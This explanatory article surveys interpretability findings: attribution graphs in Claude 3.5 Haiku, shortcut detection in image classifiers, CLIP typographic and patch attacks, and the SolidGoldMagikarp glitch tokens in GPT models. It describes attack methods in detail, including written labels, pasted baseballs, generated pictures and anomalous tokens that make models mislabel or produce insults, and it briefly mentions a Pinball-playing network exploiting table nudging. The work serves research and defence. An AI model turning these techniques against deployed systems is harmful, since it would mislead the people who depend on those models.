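# Interpretability findings that predicted or revealed unnoticed model behaviour

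## What counts as an internal finding that came before the behaviour?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers design the training process that sets the weights, but they do not choose the weights themselves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. But they can read every weight and every intermediate number that the network computes while it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use those numbers to explain how the network produces an output.

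Researchers usually start by noticing that a language model can do something. They collect prompts that call for that behaviour, then search for a small set of the model's parts that is enough to reproduce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a line of work that proceeds this way. Sometimes the internal finding comes first. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, wrote a rhyming couplet. They expected the model to improvise, but found activity for candidate rhyme words before it had begun the second line. The couplet was unremarkable, and nobody could have told from reading it when the model had settled on its last word. The researchers ran experiments on what the model wrote after they had found this activity.

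An internal-first finding is an observation of a model's weights or activations that researchers made before anyone had reported the related behaviour. Whether a case meets this definition depends on what counts as "behaviour".

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special characters. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the tokens before it, then brings over a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP handles one position at a time. It consists of many units called neurons, each of which combines its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear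 function to the result.

Both parts add their results to a running total at each position, known as the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output)

where h(0) is the embedding. From the final total the model computes a probability for every possible next token. One token joins the text, and the process repeats. The numbers at any one layer while the model processes an input are its activations.

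Because contributions add up, a researcher can ask how much each part of the model contributed to a given output, but it is harder to say what a contribution means. A single neuron often responds to several things that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis and point to a 2024 result in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

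Most current work therefore looks for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that tends to be active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a word of praise. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features and then to rebuild the original numbers from that list. In its basic form its training minimises

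(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total activity of the features)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises a long list. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a shorter list.

This procedure does not name the features. A person or another model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a label, which can be wrong or too broad. For example, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) collected twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" for *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanies the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature that someone might have labelled "say 'during'" covered only some of the cases. In a group of features about Michael Jordan, they also kept one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

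A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations at one point. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time. It can replace the MLP, which lets researchers trace how one feature influences another across layers.

The remaining two ways of interfering with a model are ablation and steering. Ablation removes or zeroes a component so that researchers can see what the model does without it. Steering raises, lowers or adds a feature while the model runs. The two overlap in practice, because many "inhibition" experiments push a feature below zero instead of switching it off.

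### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in training. The output would be "Austin" in both cases, so it doesn't reveal which method the model used. The researchers computed an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output for a single prompt.

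They began with a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the MLP neurons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on any one token. These were cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains a researcher has to follow. The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped out the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer research model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is lower than it would be on easy text.

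They then patch the copy for a particular prompt. Wherever the copy departs from the original, they add an error node, which corrects the difference but which nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original model's run. These changes guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two arrive at the output in the same way.

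Fixing those parts has a further use. It makes the influence of one feature on another linear, and an arrow in the graph gets a simple weight:

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t)

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to the number that determines whether it becomes active. Other nodes represent the prompt's tokens, the errors and the candidate outputs.

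The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning program scores each node by its total influence on the output, direct and indirect, and discards nodes with low scores. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand. For example, they put all the features related to Texas in one group and all those that promote the name of a capital in another. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. Later attempts include *ADAG* (2026), which clusters and describes the features automatically, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), in which a language model writes four or five variations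 on the original prompt as probes.

The remaining diagram for the Dallas prompt is small. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate features that promote saying a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model does use this two-step route and that it also uses a shortcut.

At this point the graph is only a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model and not Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and everything downstream of it but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other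 than a capital.

If the model reaches its answer through a Texas step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to match. To test this, the researchers then made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and picked out its California features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the original Dallas prompt, the model output "Sacramento".

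This is good evidence, though less independent than it looks. The researchers fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects, which guards against the most obvious kind of fitting. But Ameisen and colleagues say that they typically tried interventions over a range of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also froze attention patterns during the interventions. The intervention method also guarantees that some of the changes in other features will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and put most weight on the model's output, which isn't guaranteed to agree, so the output "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the drop in the Texas features.

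Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence their graphs showed between many pairs of features with the effect of real ablations, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The patched copy matched the original reasonably well one layer after an intervention, but much less closely many layers later. The graphs therefore show fairly well which features affect which, but are a poor measure of exactly how much.

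The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. It works poorly when the important step is how the model decides where to attend, because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

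According to *ADAG*, researchers found two-step circuitry very similar to that in the Dallas result in another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can now attempt such an analysis with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool that computes the graphs and runs the interventions on models that already have trained transcoders.

### New behaviours, new mechanisms and induced behaviours

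Suppose the graph had shown only the shortcut. A researcher might then have predicted that the model would fail on small towns, whose names seldom appear near the name of a state capital, even when it could identify the town's state. She could enter fifty such towns and count the errors. If the errors appeared and nobody had reported them before, she would have found a new behaviour. This is a natural-input test, in which the researcher gives the unaltered model an input and looks only at the output.

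The actual Dallas study is a different sort of result. It was already well known that language models could name state capitals. The study added a new mechanism, meaning a new account of how the model produces a known behaviour, and confirmed it with an intervention test, which alters the model's internals and checks the effect on its output.

"Sacramento" is a third kind of case, an induced behaviour, which appears only while someone is altering the model's internals. Users who type the Dallas prompt into the ordinary model should not expect to see it. It is useful as a test of the Texas step, but it would be weak as a discovery about the model in its own right, because the alteration may push activations to levels that no text ever produces. In another experiment from the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues swapped features to turn requests for antonyms into requests for synonyms, and had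 to apply six times the natural activation. An output obtained like that might reflect a tendency that some ordinary prompt could also bring out, or it might equally result from the strength of the intervention.

A new behaviour is the hardest of these to establish, mainly because the test does not depend on the tools that suggested it. The test involves no transcoder, choice of layer or frozen attention. Anyone with access to the model can repeat it, including people who think the tools are worthless, and the prediction can plainly fail. An intervention test shares features and assumptions with the graph it checks. It can also succeed for the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour by intervening is a much weaker achievement than identifying the mechanism behind it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge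 of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. A successful test on fresh natural inputs directly meets the first part of that definition. Induced behaviours belong, if anywhere, under the second part, as a form of control.

People disagree about whether finding a new mechanism counts as revealing new behaviour. Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a model as the study of pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set. If behaviour is only that, the Dallas graph revealed no new behaviour, because the model was already known to answer the same prompt with "Austin". On this view, the study only explains known behaviour, and it hardly matters that the researchers looked inside the model before they ran their tests.

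The same survey can also support the opposing view. Two models may give identical outputs on every test while one relies on a rule that generalises and the other on a brittle shortcut. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues to argue that an attribution graph can distinguish a superficial route from one that resembles understanding. The prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asks which one further symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests visual disturbances. A model could produce that phrase because it often occurs near the others. The graph showed a route through a diagnosis that the model had not written down, and intervening on that route changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits the model's second-choice diagnosis. The route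 matters a good deal to a doctor deciding whether to rely on the system, even if the answer is the same.

Both sides have a point, but they would have less to disagree about if someone named an input on which the two routes would give different outputs. The fifty small towns are an attempt to supply such inputs, although a mixed score would be hard to interpret because Claude 3.5 Haiku has both routes. With such an input, researchers can use a new mechanism to predict behaviour and check the prediction with a natural-input test. Without one, it is safer to say that they revealed how the model produces an output than that they revealed a behaviour.

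### Four facts about every case

To assign a case to one of these kinds and judge its value, readers need to know what the researchers expected, what they saw inside the model, what they tested next and on which inputs.

The expectation has to come before the behaviour is observed, because almost any internal pattern can look like a prediction in hindsight. Philosophers dispute whether coming first adds weight to evidence, but readers can at least check the order of events. In the Dallas study, it was an open question whether the model would use Texas as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that had found multi-step reasoning in language models to varying degrees, so finding the Texas step settled the question but surprised few people.

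A description of a finding should separate what the researchers observed inside the model from the label they gave it. In this case, they observed that certain features were active and had large weights in the graph. A person chose the label "Texas" after looking at examples. It also matters how many places the researchers looked before they found something to report. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own cases as a biased sample and offer them as proof that particular mechanisms exist, without claiming anything about how common those mechanisms are.

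The kind of result a case can count as depends on how the finding was tested. The Dallas study included intervention tests, which support the claim that it found a new mechanism. If the researchers had stopped at the graph, they would have had a hypothesis about a replacement model.

The Dallas study used one plain English sentence and a few variants of it. Other findings concern out-of-distribution inputs, which are kinds of input that the training data did not contain. A failure on a string that nobody would type by accident is still a behaviour of the unaltered model, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary users will encounter. It may be better evidence of what an attacker could do. The tools also work least well on strange inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and erratic capitals. The model refused, and when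 they tried to trace the refusal back to the prompt, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

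## Did looking inside image classifiers show how they could be fooled?

Some of the earliest cases come from image classifiers. A classifier scores a picture against each class on a list, such as "horse" or "car". A prediction about how to fool one is easy to check with a natural-input test, because anyone can change the picture and see whether the scores change. In four lines of work between 2016 and 2024, researchers looked inside a classifier and also made pictures that it mislabelled. The internal observation clearly came first in the work on heatmaps, activation atlases and second-order effects, but it may not have come first in the best-known case, a study of a model called CLIP.

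### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers on twenty classes. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) used it to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures many small patches of a picture, summarises the measurements as one long list of numbers and applies learned weights to it. One of their stated aims was to detect flaws and biases in the data, but nothing suggests that they expected the one they found.

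The two classifiers were about equally good at recognising horses in ordinary tests. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

The researchers then made heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a score. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score for "horse" and passes it backwards through the model. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

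share passed from unit j to unit i = (contribution of i to j ÷ total contributions to j) × (share held by j)

If a unit holds a share of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two units below it, those units get shares of 6 and 2. The process continues down to the pixels, whose shares add up to the original score. The resulting heatmap counts as an internal observation because it depends on the model's weights and activations.

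The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. On some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small text tag naming the photograph's source. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset, which came from the same online archive. The tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, according to their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

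To test the idea, they removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. The title of their paper refers to Hans, a real horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's face and failed when he couldn't see it.

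The sports car is a single example and comes with no success rate. The ordinary test pictures provide broader support, because the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones. The model was unaltered, and the heatmap came before anyone had noticed this behaviour, but the classifier was not a neural network. The researchers concede that a very attentive person could have spotted the tags by looking through the photographs, although that would not have shown that the classifier relied on them.

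Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so in 2019 the team introduced a way to sort them, Spectral Relevance Analysis. It shrinks every heatmap for a class to a small grid, usually 20 by 20, and links each one to the few others that it most resembles. If the classifier recognises horses in several distinct ways, the heatmaps should form groups with many links inside them and few between them. To count the groups, the method builds a matrix

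L = D − W

where W records which heatmaps have a link and D records how many links each one has. If the heatmaps fall into four completely separate groups, exactly four of the matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its structure) are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the researchers look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. A person then inspects the groups.

The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures fell into four groups. In one group the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted the wooden hurdles at riding events. The other two contained tagged pictures, one in portrait format and the other in landscape. Applying the same procedure to the photographs themselves did not produce these groups. The team already knew about the tag, so finding it again was a check on the method.

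The method then revealed something in the neural network that the team had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the team had padded the others by copying the edge pixels outwards. Aeroplane photographs often have plain sky at the edge, so the copied strips were often plain blue. One small group of aeroplane heatmaps was brightest on these strips.

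Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by padding the pictures in other ways. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the average aeroplane score most, while sky blue lowered it much less. In pictures without an aeroplane, adding plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, with a larger effect when the strips lay along the top and bottom. These results are average changes in score, not counts of wrong labels, so they are stronger evidence of a bias than of a way to fool the network. But they cover thousands of pictures, and the hypothesis clearly came before the tests.

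The same paper describes a case from outside image classification. The team made heatmaps for a network that plays the video game Pinball and noticed that, after long training, the flippers no longer mattered to its choices. When they watched the games, they saw that the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over the same switch. Anyone watching closely could have seen this, but the researchers argue that it would have taken many more games to be sure that the network was ignoring the flippers.

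### Baseballs and great white sharks

A heatmap shows which part of a picture mattered, but not what the network represents there. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to map what a whole layer can represent. They studied InceptionV1, which won a major image-classification contest in 2014. The network applies the same neurons to every patch of a picture, which gives one list of activations per patch.

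To make a map, they ran a million training pictures through the network and kept the activations for one randomly chosen patch from each. A program arranged the million lists on a flat surface so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers drew a grid over the surface and averaged the lists in each cell. They then generated a small picture for every cell by adjusting an image step by step until it produced activations like the cell's average. These icons resemble fur, water, lettering, fruit and so on. For each cell they also estimated how far its activations push the network towards each class:

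push towards a class = sum over neurons of (activation × rate at which the class score rises with that activation)

This is a straight-line estimate, and it is less reliable in early layers, where many steps still separate the activations from the score.

Comparing two similar classes proved useful. The researchers placed icons that favour "snorkel" on one side and those that favour "scuba diver" on the other. One icon on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, which also pushed strongly towards "steam locomotive". The network seemed to use the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", an icon on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They suggested that the same detector responded to both the stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

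The researchers then tested this by pasting a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, which changed the network's top label to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They also tried to change the label of a frying pan to "wok" by pasting noodles onto it, but this worked less well. The noodle icon had been nearer the middle of the comparison, so the map had indicated a weaker effect, but the researchers pointed this out only when explaining the result.

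In a larger test, the researchers tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training pictures of the class in question. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 2 in 5 pictures. This rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers chose the most effective corner and patch size for each picture. The higher figure counts the best of several attempts per picture, so 2 in 5 is a better measure of how accurate the predictions were. The researchers also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that its effect didn't come only from covering up the animal or object underneath.

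Comparison with a noise patch does not show how much the atlas added, because a person who had never seen the atlas might well guess that noodles go with woks. A fairer comparison would have used patches that people chose by looking at training photographs, but the study had none. The baseball is much harder to guess in advance, so it is better evidence that the atlas was useful.

Carter and colleagues say that the atlas revealed these patches "before we knew to look for them", as clear a statement of the order of events as any in these studies. They also acknowledge that many comparisons between classes yield no such patch, that they tried only one model, and that a patch optimised directly to fool the model is far more effective.

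### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, learned from pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the lists for a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction, as measured by

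similarity = (image list · text list) ÷ (length of image list × length of text list)

To use CLIP as a classifier, a person puts each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". CLIP then selects the phrase most similar to the picture.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues looked for the pictures that most strongly activate individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. One neuron responded to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to an image of the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

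If a word and a thing activate the same neuron, writing the word on a picture should make CLIP more likely to classify the picture as that thing. The researchers called this a typographic attack, and it worked. In a famous example, CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod, with near certainty. OpenAI reported that photographs of handwritten text could often fool the model, and that the attack requires only pen and paper.

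The neurons may not have led the researchers to this attack. According to the paper's notes on who did what, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that the model was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked. It is unclear from the notes whether the team made that discovery by studying neurons or by looking at CLIP's answers. Someone who knew only that CLIP could read might have thought of sticking a misleading label on an apple, so the apple is a doubtful example of a finding that came from looking inside the model first.

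The dollar-sign attack is a stronger candidate for a failure that interpretability predicted. The team trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP's neurons, with few enough connections for a person to read, and looked at which neurons counted towards each class. Gizmodo described the result for "piggy bank" as a combination of "finance" and "dolls, toys". This suggests that drawing dollar signs on something else could supply the finance part, which would be hard to guess just from knowing that CLIP can read. When the researchers drew them on a picture of a poodle, CLIP labelled it a piggy bank. This is again an example without a success rate.

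Critics soon objected that calling the apple an "iPod" was hardly an error. CLIP had to choose one name from a list, and the list had no entry for an apple with "iPod" written on it. Both "Granny Smith" and "iPod" describe something in the picture. When people gave CLIP fuller descriptions, many of the mistakes went away. Written labels can also help CLIP. Adding one with the correct class name to every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, raised its accuracy from 87.37% to 100%.

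This objection matters for the neuron account, because CLIP may be able to tell a word from the thing it names even if one neuron responds to both. Its other activations can preserve the difference, and the success of the longer descriptions suggests that they do. The neuron supports only the narrower prediction that written text will shift the scores in a certain direction. Whether the shift changes the answer depends on which other answers are available. The poodle is harder to explain with this objection, because the picture contained neither a piggy bank nor the words "piggy bank".

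The researchers found other associations inside CLIP that suggest worse failures. One neuron for the Middle East was associated with terrorism, and another responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. OpenAI proposed that tools like these might help developers anticipate harmful behaviour. This is a reasonable hope, but developers would still need to test whether a neuron's associations affect the labels CLIP assigns. Examining neurons can also miss things the model is able to do. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even from which neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron.

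### From a neuron's unrelated meanings to a misleading picture

Carter's team and Goh's team relied on people to notice a suggestive overlap. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt automated most of the search in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024). Their pictures mislead CLIP with the objects they show rather than with written words.

They first had to work out what each neuron does to the output, and the usual methods failed. In the versions of CLIP that they studied, a neuron has almost no direct effect on the final list of numbers. Removing one neuron tells a researcher little either, because others make up for the loss. So they measured what a neuron contributes by way of the attention heads in later layers:

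second-order effect = sum, over later heads and image positions, of (neuron's activation × attention to that position) × (a direction fixed by the weights)

For any one neuron, this effect was significant on fewer than 2% of pictures and pointed in roughly the same direction each time. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, the researchers could describe that direction as a weighted sum of a few of the 30,000 most common English words. The words for one neuron included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", which suggests it represents both boats and cars.

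To make CLIP label a cat as a dog, for example, the program selects the 100 neurons that most affect the choice between "cat" and "dog", then collects the words that those neurons associate with "dog", which might include "elephant". A language model writes descriptions of scenes with a cat and an elephant but no dog, and an image generator turns them into pictures. For each task, the researchers made 100 pictures and repeated the process three times. They checked the pictures by hand and removed any that showed the wrong animal or lacked the right one.

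The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP when it had only two labels to choose from. The last two columns are comparisons. In one, the program picked words by their similarity to the difference between the two class names, without using neurons. In the other, the program used 100 randomly chosen neurons.

| Picture shows | Wrong label | Selected neurons | Similar words | Random neurons |
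|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the pictures failed to fool CLIP. Apart from dogs and deer, the method worked less than one time in ten. For birds and frogs, its lead over similar words is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be chance. In the other rows the selected neurons did clearly better, and for ships and trucks neither comparison produced any successes. Word lists based on the ordinary effect of intervening on a neuron scored 6.3 at best, for dogs and deer.

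Unlike the atlas study, this one included a comparison with similar words. That comparison uses CLIP's text network but not its neurons, so the difference between the two columns is a fair estimate of what the internal analysis added. The program also chose the words before the pictures existed, so the analysis clearly came first. Gandelsman and colleagues propose using such attacks to grade interpretability methods, arguing that a better account of a model's neurons should produce more pictures that fool it. Other researchers have since built misleading inputs from circuits in language models.

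### Does written text still mislead newer models?

Researchers were still refining typographic attacks in February 2025, which suggests that the basic attack still worked. They were studying how to attack a whole set of pictures without using the same text twice, and found that an attacker should take into account how similar the text is to each picture.

The answer is less certain for the vision-language models of 2026. These models can usually reply in sentences, so they can describe an apple with a label on it, whereas CLIP had to pick one name from a list. They can still be wrong, particularly when a developer uses them to sort pictures into fixed categories, which brings back the forced choice. CLIP's results are a good reason to test newer models for the same weakness, but they don't show how often those models make the error.

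## How did a look at GPT's vocabulary uncover an unknown failure?

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who were on an AI safety training programme, noticed some odd strings while studying how GPT models arrange their vocabularies. Only afterwards did they find that ChatGPT could not repeat them. The order of discovery is clearer here than with CLIP, where it is hard to tell whether the researchers looked inside the model first. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), gives the technical details.

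### From clusters to strings that ChatGPT could not repeat

The two researchers wanted a program that could find the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen word. Such a program can't change tokens in tiny steps, as it could the pixels of a picture, because there is no token halfway between two others. They therefore adjusted embeddings, which can take any value, and kept them close to the embeddings of real tokens. This method depends on tokens with related meanings having embeddings that lie close together, which the researchers found to be true when they sorted the vocabulary into groups.

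They used a standard procedure called k-means. It places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until the groups settle. Each round reduces the total

sum over all tokens of (distance from the token to the centre of its group)²

Many of the groups made sense. To see what each one was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest its centre, which should have been a typical member. But repeated runs kept returning the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". The leading spaces are part of the tokens. Most of these tokens did not belong to the group whose centre they were nearest to.

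The researchers first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, the ones closest to zero. They then guessed that many of the tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which was correct for two of the three models they measured.

They had not yet tested how any model responded to the strings. They found little in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and tried them on davinci-instruct-beta, an older GPT-3 model, with the temperature set to 0 so that it always chose the most likely token. In the table, the first two replies come from ChatGPT and the others from the older model.

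| Kind of failure | String to repeat | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Different word | SolidGoldMagikarp | distribute |
| Number | TheNitromeFan | 182 |
| Wrong spelling | oreAndOnline | N-E-S-T-A-R-D |
| Evasion or nonsense | guiActiveUn | You are not a robot. |
| Insult | StreamerBot | You're a jerk. |
| Vague threat | externalTo | They're not going to be happy about this. |

ChatGPT usually stopped after the opening quotation mark. The older model sometimes gave different replies to the same request, which should not happen at temperature 0. The researchers suspected that several replies were almost equally likely and that tiny rounding errors determined which one appeared. The replies in the table are among the most striking of many thousands. A less striking oddity was more common. The researchers estimated that about 15% of the replies contained " newcom", a piece of the word "newcomer".

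To make a fuller list, the researchers asked the older model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand it had got wrong. This left 374 tokens. They judged 133 of them "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly fragments that the models completed, such as "bsite", which they turned into "website". The embeddings supplied the first examples, but most of the systematic search was ordinary prompting.

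This is a good example of a finding that began with a model's internals and was confirmed by a test on natural inputs. The researchers tried the strings out of curiosity, so the finding was not a prediction. They studied the embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, and had no access to those of GPT-3 or ChatGPT. ChatGPT users on Reddit may have come across a similar failure by accident a couple of weeks earlier.

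### How a model comes to have tokens it hardly knows

Developers build the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before they train the model. GPT models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A long string can therefore get its own token if it is common enough in the sample.

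" SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" were the names of Reddit users in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments. Their names were probably common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but OpenAI probably left most of this text out when it trained the models. The tokens stayed in the vocabulary even though the models hardly ever saw them.

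An input embedding gets a correction from training only when its token appears in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears, and weight decay applies to its embedding, then

embedding after n steps = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ × starting embedding

where η is the size of a training step and λ is the strength of the decay. If each step shrinks the embedding by 0.003%, only about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding stays at its random starting value. Either way, the later layers receive numbers that carry no information about the string.

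Later work supports this account. The post *Glitch Token Catalog* describes a search through OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, for rare or missing tokens. It traces every GPT-2 token on a list of unidentified ones to a source, except for two strings made of question marks and hyphens. The evidence is more direct for StarCoder2, a code model whose developers published the text used to train its tokenizer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several of the model's long, barely trained tokens to a single document that demonstrates very long variable names in Java.

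The account explains why a model would fail to repeat such a token, but not why " SolidGoldMagikarp" came out as "distribute" rather than another word.

### Does it matter that the tokens were near the centre?

Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether closeness to the centre itself stopped a model from repeating a token. They measured distances from the centre in three models, then gave each model three examples of correct repetition followed by an odd token. For comparison, they did the same with 100 nonsense strings.

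| Model | Typical distance of the odd tokens nearest or farthest from the centre | Average distance of all tokens | Odd tokens repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.53 | 3.39 | 18 of 85 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.33 | 1.84 | 43 of 85 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string, each made of several well-trained tokens, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the models fail on anything unfamiliar. The distances are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 XL, the odd tokens were among the farthest from the centre, and that model repeated more of them. This fits the idea that being close to the centre causes the failure, but the researchers also suggested that the embeddings had stayed near their starting values, which might differ between models.

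Another contributor to LessWrong, the forum where the posts appeared, offered a geometric argument. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations h by that token's output weights e, and chooses the highest score. Suppose that one token's weights are a weighted average of the others':

e₀ = a₁e₁ + … + aₙeₙ, with positive a's that add up to 1

If a token's embedding e₀ is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, its score, h·e₀, is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the largest of them. At temperature 0, the model would therefore never choose that token. In a test with 3 million random values of h and GPT-J's embeddings, 510 tokens never had the highest score, including 85 of the 133 weird ones. But many ordinary letters and digits never had the highest score either, and the other 48 weird tokens sometimes did.

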